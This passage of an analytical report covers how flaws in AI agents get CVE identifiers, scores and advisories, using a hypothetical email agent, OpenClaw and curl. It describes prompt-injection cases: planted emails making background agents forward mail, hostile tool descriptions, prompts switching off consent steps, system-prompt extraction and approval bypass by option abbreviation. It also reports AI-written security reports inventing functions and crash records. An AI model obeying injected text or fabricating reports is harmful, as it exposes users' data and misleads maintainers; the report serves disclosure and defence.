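### Where a small project gets an identifier

More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can assign CVE identifiers. Large companies such as Amazon and GitLab do so for their own products, and the CNA with the most appropriate scope has the right of first refusal. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines, or does not reply within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier.

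Mailhand's maintainer is not a CNA and so has no right of first refusal. A project hosted on GitHub can most easily get an identifier by asking GitHub, which is a CNA, while drafting the advisory. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that GitHub had published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by August, which one of its staff believed to be an annual record for any CNA. GitHub assigned an identifier to a flaw in Lavish, a web page editor that works with an AI agent. The flaw let any website the user visited read files from the user's computer and queue instructions for the agent. The record links to the project's advisory and to version 0.1.43, which contains the fix.

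A finder can also go to a research CNA, a company or group that assigns identifiers for flaws in other people's software. VulnCheck and VulDB are two of the busiest. VulnCheck issued 8,311 records in the 180 days to mid-November 2026 and GitHub issued 7,892, according to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. A research CNA should make a reasonable effort to notify the maintainer before assigning an identifier, but it does not need the maintainer's consent.

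The programme is also testing a role for frontier AI companies, whose models can find flaws in other people's software faster than existing procedures can handle them. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a company must notify the maintainer before publication and offer a choice of CNA. If the maintainer is not a CNA and no other CNA has acted within 72 hours, the company can assign and publish the identifier. A maintainer who reads project email only at weekends could miss this deadline. However, the company must supply reproducible evidence and have a person validate the finding, and it should propose a fix if feasible. The pilot is intended for products in meaningful use, and it is unclear whether 10,000 users would be enough.

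MITRE acts as CNA of last resort for software that no other CNA covers. It prefers requests from the supplier but accepts one from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached, provided the claim is unique and valid under CVE rules. MITRE does not coordinate disclosure, so the finder and maintainer have to agree on dates themselves. It also tends to favor covering many flaws over detailing each one, so a record for a little-known project may lack a CVSS score or a weakness type.

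At a forum in July 2026, Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described growing queues at the CNAs of last resort. AI tools now find flaws in abandoned projects where nobody is clearly responsible for assigning a number, and overloaded suppliers struggle to validate findings in time. According to the CVE Program's forum notes (2026), other participants complained of reports that demonstrated no security impact and reports that ignored a product's trust model, both of which OpenClaw's maintainers would recognise.

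### If the maintainer declines or does not answer

A flaw can usually receive a CVE identifier even if a solo maintainer refuses or does not respond. The finder can request one from a research CNA or from MITRE, and CNAs of last resort may choose not to notify a supplier who is not a CNA. So Mailhand's maintainer could first learn of a CVE record from a user who had seen it.

The maintainer can then dispute the record. If the dispute succeeds, the CNA may withdraw it and explain why. If the two sides can't agree, the CNA can keep the record with a "disputed" tag and a note of the disagreement. MITRE finds that disputes after publication are more common than disputes beforehand, and that they can arise when the supplier had no security process or communication broke down. Both problems are likely in a one-person project.

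CNAs should also assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, which matters a great deal for a design weakness. However, the rules require publication. A CNA may reserve a number during an embargo, but it must reject the number if nobody eventually discloses the flaw. The record also needs at least one public reference with details of the flaw. If Mailhand's maintainer and a finder agreed to keep the bank-statement email private until a complete fix existed, they could end up with a reserved number that no user or scanner would ever see.

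LangAlpha, an open-source agent, received a CVE identifier although the record lists no fixed version. The agent retrieves web pages and can run shell commands, so instructions planted in a page could make it run an attacker's code and steal stored passwords and keys. The record credits three finders, who appear to have worked through the company Lasso Security, and cites Lasso's advisory. VulnCheck reserved the identifier on 12 October 2026, the details became public on 15 October, and the record was published on 20 October. It covers all versions up to 2026.09.07 and lists no advisory from the project.

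### CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection

Each CVE record must give the type or cause of the flaw, and CNAs should take it from MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. The entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. MITRE places it under the broader entry for command injection.

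CWE-1427 suits a flaw in how software assembles a prompt, but it fits indirect injection less well. MITRE warns that the root cause may be a different weakness if the real problem is that the software used third-party sources it should not have trusted. By that standard, the bank-statement email might belong under another entry, perhaps one about missing authorisation. CNAs often use CWE-1427 for indirect injection anyway, as VulnCheck did for LangAlpha.

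CIRCL's database listed 29 CVE records citing CWE-1427 in mid-November 2026. A month earlier, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a related European database, had listed 19. These numbers are tiny compared with the 46,959 records the CVE programme published in the year to October 2025, and they almost certainly understate how many flaws involve injection. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* describes a study in which AI agents classified about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and put roughly 0.52% of them, or some 670, in a category for attacks on AI systems. That category is broader than prompt injection, but the count suggests that CNAs file many prompt injection flaws under other weaknesses.

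One of the 29 records probably cites this entry by mistake. It describes an attack that gets an installer from Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment, to load the wrong file. The description mentions language models only where it repeats the name of the weakness.

### What the records name as the flaw

Most of the records blame something more specific than the model's willingness to follow instructions. The table gives seven of them.

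| Record | What the CNA treated as the flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Injection could reveal the contents of a private issue | Versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 |
| OpenHuman, CVE-2026-54140 | Tool descriptions from outside servers entered the prompt unchecked | Version 0.57.13 |
| OpenHuman, CVE-2026-54142 | Background agents could act without approval | Version 0.57.13 |
| Amazon Strands, CVE-2026-78379 | A prompt could switch off the consent step | Version 0.8.5 |
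| Vibe-Trading, CVE-2026-114107 | The model's commands ran with no allowlist or approval | Version 0.1.7 |
| LangAlpha, CVE-2026-109440 | The model's commands ran with no allowlist or approval | None listed |
| REMS, CVE-2026-126767 | A chat assistant revealed its hidden instructions | None listed |

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, published its record in February 2025. On GitLab, a private issue is a discussion page for a bug or task that only certain people can see. The GCVE copy of the record describes the result, an attacker reading a private issue, and mentions injection as the means. Thacker asks for this kind of naming. The record lists which versions to install but not what GitLab changed, so another developer could not copy the fix.

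Amazon's record of a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, a library of ready-made tools for building agents, is much more informative. One tool runs Python code and first asks a person for consent, unless the `non_interactive_mode` setting is turned on. Another tool, `batch`, calls other tools and passed this setting on to them. An attacker whose text reached the model could get it to run Python code through `batch` without asking for consent. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5.

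Amazon had dealt with a very similar bug a few weeks earlier. A crafted prompt could directly switch off the consent step in the library's shell tool, according to vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page of short summaries of CVE records. A third record followed in October, for a prompt that turned off the masking of passwords and keys. Each bug needed a separate code change, so Amazon assigned three identifiers rather than one for "prompt injection in Strands". Amazon has a security team and is its own CNA, but Mailhand's approval bug is the same sort of flaw, and one person could describe it just as precisely.

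OpenHuman is a desktop assistant that connects to a user's Gmail, Slack and Notion accounts. CVE-2026-54140 concerns its handling of MCP servers, outside programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each server sends names and descriptions of its tools, and OpenHuman copied them word for word into the model's input on every turn, so a hostile server could put instructions in a description. OpenHuman had an injection detector, but it checked only the user's messages. The developers therefore cannot use Rule 4.1.6 as an excuse, because the attack used an input that the detector did not check rather than evading the detector. Version 0.57.13 cleans and validates the descriptions. That should stop crude attacks, but a plausible sentence in a tool description may still influence the model.

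CVE-2026-54142 is the closest match in these records to the bank-statement email. OpenHuman's background agents process newly synchronised content, by default every 20 minutes. An attacker could send the user an email with instructions that made such an agent forward messages or disclose stored information, without the user clicking on anything. OpenHuman had an approval step, but its developers had designed it to treat actions outside a chat as already authorised. The flaw was therefore in the step's design, not in a check that failed to work as intended.

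There is precedent for giving the bank-statement email flaw an identifier, even though Mailhand has no approval step for email that an attacker could bypass. Vibe-Trading, a trading agent, had no approval step either. It passed the model's commands straight to the operating system, and in its standard container (a packaged environment for running software), they ran with full administrator rights. VulnCheck named the missing allowlist and approval step in the CVE record and scored the flaw 8.7. The project published an advisory, and VulnCheck lists version 0.1.7 as unaffected.

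VulnCheck went further when it assigned a CVE identifier to a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree. A logged-in user could persuade the product's chat assistant to reveal its system prompt, and the stated harm is that knowing the prompt helps an attacker write better injections. That is very close to pure steering, and it is hard to see how the flaw satisfies rule 4.1.2 unless the system prompt was confidential.

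VulnCheck assigned the identifiers for Vibe-Trading, LangAlpha and REMS, so these precedents show one research CNA's practice more than a consensus among 530 CNAs. CVE records also cover only successful requests, so they can't show how often CNAs refuse similar ones. Nor do they establish how many people maintain OpenHuman, Vibe-Trading or LangAlpha. But none of the identifiers depended on the project having a security team, and VulnCheck could have assigned one to a flaw in Mailhand in the same way.

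### Scoring an attack that works only sometimes

CVSS has no field for how often an attack succeeds. The closest metric in version 3.1 is attack complexity, which is "high" if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and "low" if the attacker can expect the attack to work repeatedly.

The OpenHuman email attack, CVE-2026-54142, has a score of 8.7 with high complexity. The vuln.today summary mentions that the model does not comply every time, which is presumably part of the reason. For a flaw like this one, whose effects reach beyond the vulnerable program, the version 3.1 formula is:

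score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Impact is about 5.76 if the attack seriously harms confidentiality and integrity but not availability, which reproduces the published score. Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by four weights, for network access, complexity, privileges and user involvement:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.22

The sum is 7.98, and multiplying by 1.08 gives 8.62, which rounds up to 8.7. The 0.44 is the weight for high complexity. The low-complexity weight of 0.77 would raise exploitability to 3.89 and the score to the maximum of 10. The model's unreliability can therefore lower this score by at most 1.3 points, and the reduction is the same whether the attack works on 2% of attempts or 70%. Sending the same email many times also raises the chance of success, as CAISI's repeated trials showed, but the base score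 does not account for this.

CNAs don't apply even this coarse adjustment consistently. VulnCheck rated attack complexity low for Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, although both attacks work only if the model follows the injected instructions. It rated complexity high for Vikunja, a task manager that placed project titles inside a coding agent's trusted instructions, and that flaw scored only 2.1. The low score comes mostly from other fields, because the attacker needs an account and VulnCheck judged the damage slight. Yet OpenClaw's folder-name flaw, which also put an outsider's text among trusted instructions, scored 8.6.

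The severity score also depends on the CVSS version. Version 4.0 separates the effort of evading defences from "attack requirements", the conditions that must already hold on the target. Amazon scored the Strands consent bypass under both versions. Under 3.1, it rated attack complexity as high, and the score was 8.1 ("high"). Under 4.0, it rated attack complexity as low with attack requirements present, and the score was 9.2 ("critical").

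According to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), speakers at an October 2025 workshop said that organisations using CVE records mostly adopt the CNA's base score unchanged. A security team that prioritises bugs by score would then rank the Strands bug differently depending on which of Amazon's two scores its scanner displayed.

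## Do advisories and identifiers reach the people who run the agent?

A severity score helps only the people who see it. Suppose Mailhand's maintainer fixes the approval bug in version 1.4.2, publishes an advisory on GitHub that evening and requests a CVE identifier. The maintainer has done everything coordinated disclosure requires, but the 10,000 people who installed Mailhand are still running the old version. Several databases will republish the warning, but they are built for developers and security teams.

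### From the advisory to the scanner

The advisory first appears on the security page of Mailhand's repository. Anyone can read it there, and GitHub notifies the people, mostly developers, who have asked for the project's security alerts. Someone who installed Mailhand from a video tutorial will probably not see it.

GitHub's curators then decide whether to add the advisory to the GitHub Advisory Database as a reviewed entry. They identify the affected package, compare the version numbers with the release history and look for duplicates. Only reviewed entries trigger alerts from Dependabot, the GitHub service that warns developers when their project depends on a package with a known flaw.

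The review covers packages in supported registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. If Mailhand's install command downloads the program directly from its repository, curators may have no package to match. Many projects are outside these registries. In 2025, for the first time, GitHub issued more CVE records for software outside the supported registries (1,480) than inside them (1,423), according to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*.

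Publishing Mailhand on npm would not help most of its users either. Dependabot alerts the owners of repositories that list Mailhand as a dependency, and someone who runs it on a laptop has no such repository.

*Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of the 288,604 advisories in its database by August 2025, or 8.2%. The figure is low mainly because the database includes so much software that Dependabot doesn't cover, possibly including Mailhand. All of the unreviewed entries came from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which covers every kind of software, and GitHub says curators have already looked at most of them and found no supported package. The figure therefore doesn't mean that automatic alerts miss 92% of known flaws. GitHub's explanation also weakens a UC Irvine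 estimate that clearing the queue would take about 95 years, which Gooding (2026) cites in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*.

Delay has become a more serious problem. From mid-2022 to August 2025, GitHub's median time to review an advisory that a project published on its platform was about 11 hours, and it reviewed 95% within five days. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured the same wait for 2026 and found a median of 0.4 days for reviewed entries that appeared in January, 5.7 days in May and 41.4 days in September. These figures leave out advisories still awaiting review when the researchers collected their data.

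GitHub attributes the delay to volume. Projects published about 650 advisories a week in January and more than 5,000 a week at the height of the spring surge, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). GitHub's curators published a record 1,560 reviewed entries in May. At that pace, they would need over three months to review the advisories from one peak week, although many of those probably concern software that GitHub doesn't cover. GitHub gives priority to severe flaws and to projects with a large impact, so an advisory for a little-known agent will probably wait longer. GitHub won't skip its checks, because widespread false alerts could do more harm than a delay. That is reasonable, but attackers can study Mailhand's public code change while the advisory waits.

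The CVE record is easier to get. During the surge, GitHub assigned identifiers for 91–94% of the requests it received. But many company scanners also need the details that NVD analysts add to the record, which can include a severity score, a weakness type and a standard machine-readable product name. NVD fell far behind on this work, called enrichment, in 2024, and CISA began adding some of the information itself.

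These steps can take weeks even when they go fairly well, as they did for OpenClaw's CVE-2026-28480. OpenClaw identified approved Telegram contacts by username, so a stranger who picked up a discarded username could pass as its previous owner. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.2.14, released in mid-February. VulnCheck published the CVE record on 5 March, and CISA added its assessment on 9 March (GCVE, 2026). CISA knew of no exploitation but judged that an attacker could automate the attack.

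Scanners also depend on names, and OpenClaw had been called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), a public list of its flaws built by the security engineer Jerry Gamblin, recommends searching under all three names. One CVE record lists the product as "clawdbot". Another uses the new name but still points to the old npm package, so a scanner looking only for a package called "openclaw" could miss that record.

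Some Mailhand users would benefit from this work. If someone installed Mailhand on a work computer, their employer's scanner might find the old version, and the security team could update or remove it. Home users don't run scanners. For the bank-statement email, an employer's scanner could only report that every version is affected, so the security team would have to choose between removing Mailhand and accepting the risk.

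### The OpenClaw advisory surge

In February and March 2026, OpenClaw produced so many advisories that security specialists began to argue about whether CVE identifiers were still necessary. Peter Steinberger had started the project alone in November 2025, but it had several maintainers by the time of the surge. In mid-February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would transfer OpenClaw to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026).

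OpenClaw published more than 200 GitHub advisories within three weeks of going viral, and its security page listed 255 by 10 March. Many described boundary bypasses. One of the most severe, with a CVSS score of 9.9, was much like Mailhand's approval bug. OpenClaw blocked the dangerous command option `--compress-program` but accepted the abbreviation `--compress-prog`, so the command ran without approval.

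Only some of the advisories had CVE identifiers. VulnCheck asked a CVE working group to let it call "dibs" on 170 that had none. Calling dibs is an informal way for a CVE Numbering Authority to tell the others that it intends to evaluate a flaw and may assign an identifier, so that two authorities don't do the same work. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon said that clients were interested in these flaws and that the company wanted them to have identifiers before attackers exploited them.

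VulnCheck had already contacted two OpenClaw maintainers. One did not reply, and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." That position is understandable, because a project can publish a GitHub advisory (GHSA) without waiting for anyone, while requesting a CVE means filling in more forms and waiting for another organisation.

MITRE, acting as a top-level supervisor of CNAs, refused the request. Its representative replied that dibs applies to a particular vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, and that having many advisories from one supplier did not justify claiming them as a group. The working group closed the request, and VulnCheck accepted that a mass claim was probably the wrong format. CNAs could still assign identifiers one at a time.

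Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore thought MITRE was being pedantic when somebody had offered to do the work. Alexandre Dulaunoy of CIRCL asked why flaws with public, documented GitHub advisories needed CVE identifiers at all. He wanted people to treat several sources as equals rather than rely on a single hierarchy. Leonardo Lanzi, who heads the Italian response team GARR-CERT, added that a single archive is a single point of failure. Bressers agreed that this might be the right direction in the long term, and Gooding quotes him as saying that the more mature security programmes already use other identifiers. But he still sees many groups ignore anything without a CVE number.

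Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, soon gave Dulaunoy's side a practical example. It issued a warning about OpenClaw on 24 March that cited GitHub advisories, and began adding CVE numbers on 1 April, according to CIRCL's revision history (2026). A second CIRCL record shows that the BSI began adding CVE numbers to another warning, dated 6 April, on 20 April. A national agency with specialist staff could therefore warn people one or two weeks before the identifiers arrived, while a company whose scanner reads only CVE records would have had to wait for them.

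### What was assigned afterwards

CNAs eventually assigned CVE identifiers to a large share of the flaws. By 11 March, Gamblin's tracker listed 81 CVE records for OpenClaw, 46 of them dated 5 March. As late as June, VulnCheck updated a record about insecure file permissions in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.24 (GCVE, 2026).

Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh, 2026) counted 495 CVE records from the first half of 2026 with OpenClaw as the vendor. Among named vendors, only Linux, Google and Microsoft had more. By late September, GitHub had 629 reviewed OpenClaw advisories, and the aggregator vuln.today listed 695 CVE records on its *Openclaw* page, the newest dated 30 September.

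These totals cover different periods and count different things, so the gaps between them don't measure new flaws. Kroah-Hartman's figure appears to group records by the exact spelling of the vendor's name, which would leave out those filed under lowercase "openclaw" or "clawdbot".

A high number of CVE records is also poor evidence that a program is unusually dangerous. Another participant in the discussion found OpenClaw's count scary for such a new project, but Kroah-Hartman praised the maintainers for documenting their flaws. He pointed out that many commercial vendors report only the flaws they consider serious. A small agent may have no CVE records because no one has looked for flaws in it.

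Many of OpenClaw's advisories would also not apply to a given user. Some of those collected by GitLab describe flaws in optional plugins for Twitch, Microsoft Teams, Matrix and phone calls, which affect only people who installed the plugins. Other flaws can be exploited only by an attacker who already has a login to the gateway, or only if the user has turned on a setting that is off by default. A home user who did find the security page would have to work out which of 255 notices applied, which would be hard because they probably don't know what a gateway is.

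### Flowise: a warning months before the attacks

Even a quick fix and a prominent warning can leave people exposed. Flowise, an open-source tool for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen, is backed by a company that Workday bought in August 2025. One of its blocks ran text from a settings field as code, so an attacker could take control of the server. The developers fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6. Its record, CVE-2025-59528, appeared in September 2025 with the maximum CVSS score of 10, and confirmed attacks came months later.

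Such an interval is common. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days between the publication of a CVE record and the flaw's entry in the company's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 120 days in 2025. The median covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws never reach the list. Some attackers are much faster, and about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days in the first half of 2026.

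Flowise's administrators therefore had plenty of time to update, and a longer embargo would not have helped those who didn't. They were also easier to reach than Mailhand's users. Someone running Flowise for a company may well have a scanner, which would list a flaw with a score of 10 at the top. If warnings fail there, a home user is unlikely to hear about a flaw through the same channels.

### Counting outdated installations

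It is hard to find out how many people are still running a vulnerable agent. OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks on GitHub by 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither number measures how many people run the program. Download counts can overstate the number of users because they include repeated installations and automated tests.

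Security companies often scan the internet for servers that respond like a particular program, but this can miss most users of a personal agent. OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the same computer by default, so a scan mainly finds people who changed that setting or put the gateway behind a public address.

Two scans can also give different counts when the number of servers hasn't changed. A company that adds up a month of results may count one machine several times as its internet address changes, which a single-day count avoids. Scanners may also differ in whether they recognise OpenClaw's earlier names, and some of the servers they find are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. So a small count from one company followed by a large one from another is weak evidence of growth. Repeated scans by the same method are better evidence, but they don't show whether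 a server is vulnerable unless they also identify its version.

Exposure to the internet is the wrong measure of prompt injection risk, because a copy of Mailhand that no scan can find still reads email from strangers.

The maintainer could get a better count by having Mailhand check for new versions and include its version number in the request. This would show how many active copies had moved to 1.4.2. It would also give the maintainer a record of users' IP addresses, so the maintainer should disclose the check in Mailhand and keep as little of the data as possible.

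### Channels that can reach non-technical users

People who don't read advisories can still receive a fix or a warning through the program itself or through the place they got it from.

| Channel | Who receives it | Approval bug | Bank-statement email | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic update | Copies that are online and have an updater | Installs the fix | Can add a confirmation step before sending | A bad release reaches everyone |
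| Warning inside the program | People who use a version that checks for notices | Can ask the user to update | Can explain how to disconnect files or mail | Users may dismiss it, and attackers can imitate it |
| Safer default in a new release | People who install that release | Can help only if it blocks the risky commands | Can require confirmation or turn off sending | Some users will complain or switch it back |
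| Removal from a registry or marketplace | People about to install | Keeps the old version from new users | Helps only if the maintainer withdraws the whole program | Existing copies stay as they are |

Most of these channels have to exist before anyone reports a flaw. If Mailhand 1.4.1 has no updater and never checks for notices, the maintainer can add both to version 1.4.2, but people still running 1.4.1 won't have them. For a new agent, a simple update check in the first release may do more for users than a detailed disclosure policy written a year later.

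A warning inside the program can be far more specific than an advisory. Mailhand has a record of the user's accounts, so it could show a notice about a Slack flaw only to people who have connected Slack. It should display the notice through ordinary code in a fixed part of its window. If the notice went through the model instead, it would be another piece of outside text containing instructions for the agent, and an attacker could email a fake version. Users who get used to security messages in a chat might also trust a fake one there.

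Safer defaults are the best response to the bank-statement email because they protect people who never learn there was a problem. But OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that users complained when restrictions on the agent's workspace were tighter, while looser restrictions could lead to security incidents. Steinberger described the balance between convenience and safety as hard to find. Also, if Mailhand's installer saved the old default in each user's settings file, the new release may keep it as if the user had chosen it. The maintainer would then have to write code that changes the saved setting and tells the user why.

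Removing a vulnerable version from the registry protects people who haven't installed the program yet. If the video tutorial's command specifies Mailhand 1.4.1, every new viewer who runs it will install the approval bug, even if the maintainer has published advisories. Removing that version makes the command fail, which is safer but may send a confused viewer to an unofficial copy. On npm, the maintainer can instead deprecate the version, which shows a warning during installation, but a beginner could easily miss it among the other output. Asking the video's creator to correct the command might work better than either.

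A hosted service avoids much of this, because its operator can update every user at once. In February 2026 the founder of ai.com advertised a hosted version of OpenClaw for people without technical skills. Willison thought it looked like vaporware, because visitors could only reserve a name. For a solo maintainer, hosting would mean paying for servers and becoming responsible for 10,000 people's email.

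### The risks of automatic updates

Automatic updates reach the most existing users, but an attacker who took over the maintainer's account could use them to send malicious code to those same users. A malicious version of Mailhand could read mail and run commands on thousands of computers overnight. Attackers have already used this route to publish a malicious release of the coding agent Cline. GitHub published 7,197 advisories about malicious packages in 2025, 69% more than in 2024, largely because of big campaigns on npm.

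Delaying new releases gives people time to notice a malicious one before it spreads. In July 2026 GitHub made Dependabot hold back new releases for three days, and PyPI also introduced a delay, according to the security company Pixee's *The Week the Defenders Bet on Time* (2026). This holds back genuine fixes too, but three days is short compared with VulnCheck's median of 80 days before known exploitation. A maintainer fixing a flaw already under attack would want to skip the wait, but an attacker with access to the maintainer's account could also label a malicious release as urgent. Skipping the wait should therefore require a second person's approval, and a solo maintainer would have to find someone willing to give it.

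The delay also works only if somebody examines the release during those three days. Researchers and security companies watch popular packages closely, but they may not look at Mailhand. The maintainer could send each release to a few volunteers first. They would catch an update that crashes or deletes settings, but probably not well-hidden malware.

Even a legitimate update can create a new risk. If version 1.5 of Mailhand adds the ability to make payments, an automatic update would give that ability to an agent whose users agreed only to an email assistant. The maintainer can release security fixes separately and install them automatically, but ask users before installing any release that gives the agent access to something new.

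For Mailhand, automatic security updates after a short delay are probably safer than no automatic updates. Without them, most of the 10,000 copies may keep the approval bug for as long as they are in use, because the maintainer has no other way to change a program on someone else's computer. The case for automatic updates is weaker if only a password protects the maintainer's release account, since anyone who stole it could send a malicious update to every user.

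## Can a solo maintainer handle the reports, and do bug bounties help?

Automatic updates help only after the maintainer has written a fix, and Mailhand's maintainer has a few evenings a week for all the project's work. Security reports arrive without warning and take up some of those evenings. Large companies hire people to handle reports, and many run a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws that meet its rules. A solo maintainer usually has neither staff nor budget. With AI tools, producing a report now takes much less work than checking one.

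### The work in one report

Much of the best evidence comes from curl, a free data-transfer program and library that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg founded it almost 30 years ago and has worked on it full time since 2019. It also has a security team of seven experienced maintainers, so it can handle far more work than Mailhand can.

According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), when a report arrives, the curl team tests any code the finder supplied, asks follow-up questions and decides whether the flaw is a security problem, which can take from hours to several days. If it is, they agree on a severity with the finder and write a first patch. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) points out that someone also has to work out which release introduced the flaw, write an advisory and keep the finder informed.

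In 2025 he estimated that each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, gives a similar range of two to eight hours in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

Mailhand's approval bug would fall at the low end. The maintainer types a permitted command followed by a forbidden one, sees that both run, and can test the fix the same way. The bank-statement email takes much longer to check because it works only sometimes. Suppose it succeeds on one attempt in ten and each attempt is independent. The chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is then:

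1 − 0.9ⁿ

The maintainer has a 65% chance of seeing the attack work within ten attempts and a 95% chance within 29. Each attempt requires resetting the test mailbox and, if Mailhand uses a commercial model, paying for another run.

Testing a partial fix is harder. If the maintainer adds a filter and wants to be 95% confident that the attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time, it has to fail about 300 times in a row. Even then, the result covers only one wording and one model. A confirmation step in ordinary code is far easier to test, because the maintainer only has to check that no message can be sent until the user clicks to confirm.

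### How many reports arrive

Robinson estimates that a popular open-source project used to receive two or three reports a week, and a less popular project about one a month. At one report a month, Mailhand's maintainer would spend two to eight hours a month on reports, which is probably manageable. At three a week, the maintainer would spend six to 24 hours a week on them, on top of a job.

The rate at curl has risen well past that. The project averaged about six reports a month from 2019 to late 2024 and three or four a week in September 2025. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg mentioned 18 in 24 hours in his weekly email of 18 May 2026. In October about ten a day arrived over a weekend and the following days, according to his weekly email of 24 October 2026.

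The quality of the reports also changed, at first for the worse. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of submissions used to be genuine vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. Based on his estimate of the time involved, the team was spending at least 30 hours for each real flaw. Many of the bad reports were what maintainers call AI slop. One example, in Stenberg's (2026) slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, cited a function that didn't exist and included an invented crash record.

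Then the tools improved. By April 2026, the share of curl's reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had passed its level before the slop began, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. In August, GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said at the DEF CON security conference that slop had filled the first four months of the year but that most reports since then had been valid, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

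Maintainers' workload did not fall as reports improved. Ficorilli said flawed reports had become so convincing that a maintainer may find it easier to make the suggested change than to prove it unnecessary. In an agent, a needless "fix" could remove something users rely on. Stenberg wrote in his slides that higher-quality reports also take longer to assess. A report can also describe a real bug but overstate its importance. About 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received in 2026 before November described real bugs with no security impact.

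Many people at the CVE Program's online forum in July 2026 had the same experience, and some said they were getting ten times as many reports as before. Open-source maintainers tended to say that automation had saved them little manual work, while researchers were more positive about it. The forum's survey probably overstates how widespread the problem is, because about half of those who answered worked on receiving and checking reports, and the organisers treated it as a trial run. But it suggests that finders have gained more from AI tools than the people who receive their reports have.

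Reviewing the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than the scan itself. In a calculation by the company Contrast Security, which Stenberg quotes in his slides, an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, a security engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them, which is nearly a year of full-time work and would cost about $128,000. This doesn't include time to fix the flaws.

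### Reports about agents

An agent project that becomes famous can receive many security reports, as OpenClaw did. Its founder, Peter Steinberger, writes in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the project received 1,309 reports through GitHub's advisory system between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, they closed 95.

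Some of the invalid reports treated the agent's ability to run commands as a vulnerability. Others assumed the attacker already had the user's login token. OpenClaw judged validity by its own scope rule, so the 746 may include some injection-only reports that another project would have accepted. Someone still had to read them all. Steinberger writes that a security report used to be a reason to stop all other work, which was annoying five times a year but impossible 15 times a day.

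He also blamed GitHub's tools. Only administrators could see private reports, so he could not easily share the work with other maintainers, according to MEXC's *OpenClaw founder rips into ‘mess’ of GitHub’s security vulnerability reporting*. Mailhand has only one administrator, but the restriction would be a problem if its maintainer wanted help from a trusted volunteer.

Duplicate reports add to the load because several people run similar tools on the same code. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), the maintainer who writes Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about Node.js (a system for running JavaScript outside a browser), describes reviewing 20 to 40 security reports a week. Almost all are AI-written, and they usually come with three to five duplicates. The newsletter quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who argues that private lists make duplication worse because finders can't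 see each other's reports.

It is hard to say how much of this will reach a project like Mailhand. OpenClaw and curl attract finders because finding a flaw in either builds a reputation. Curl was unusual in 2025 even among open-source projects that paid bounties. HackerOne, which hosted its programme, found that reports to comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails stayed flat or fell slightly. By October 2026, however, Stenberg's list of overloaded projects ranged from the Linux kernel and Firefox to Vikunja, the task manager with the coding-agent flaw. Anyone who automatically scans hundreds of agent projects has little reason to skip the obscure ones.

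### What a bounty buys

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes the products and flaws it covers, with a range of payments. Someone who finds a flaw submits a report, usually through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Staff at the company or the platform check the report, and the company pays if it meets the rules. More severe flaws normally earn more.

The company attracts skilled people who might otherwise look elsewhere, and it gets a private channel that finders already know how to use. It often gets some control over publication too, because many programmes ask finders to wait for permission before disclosing anything. A finder who breaks the rules can lose the payment or access to the programme.

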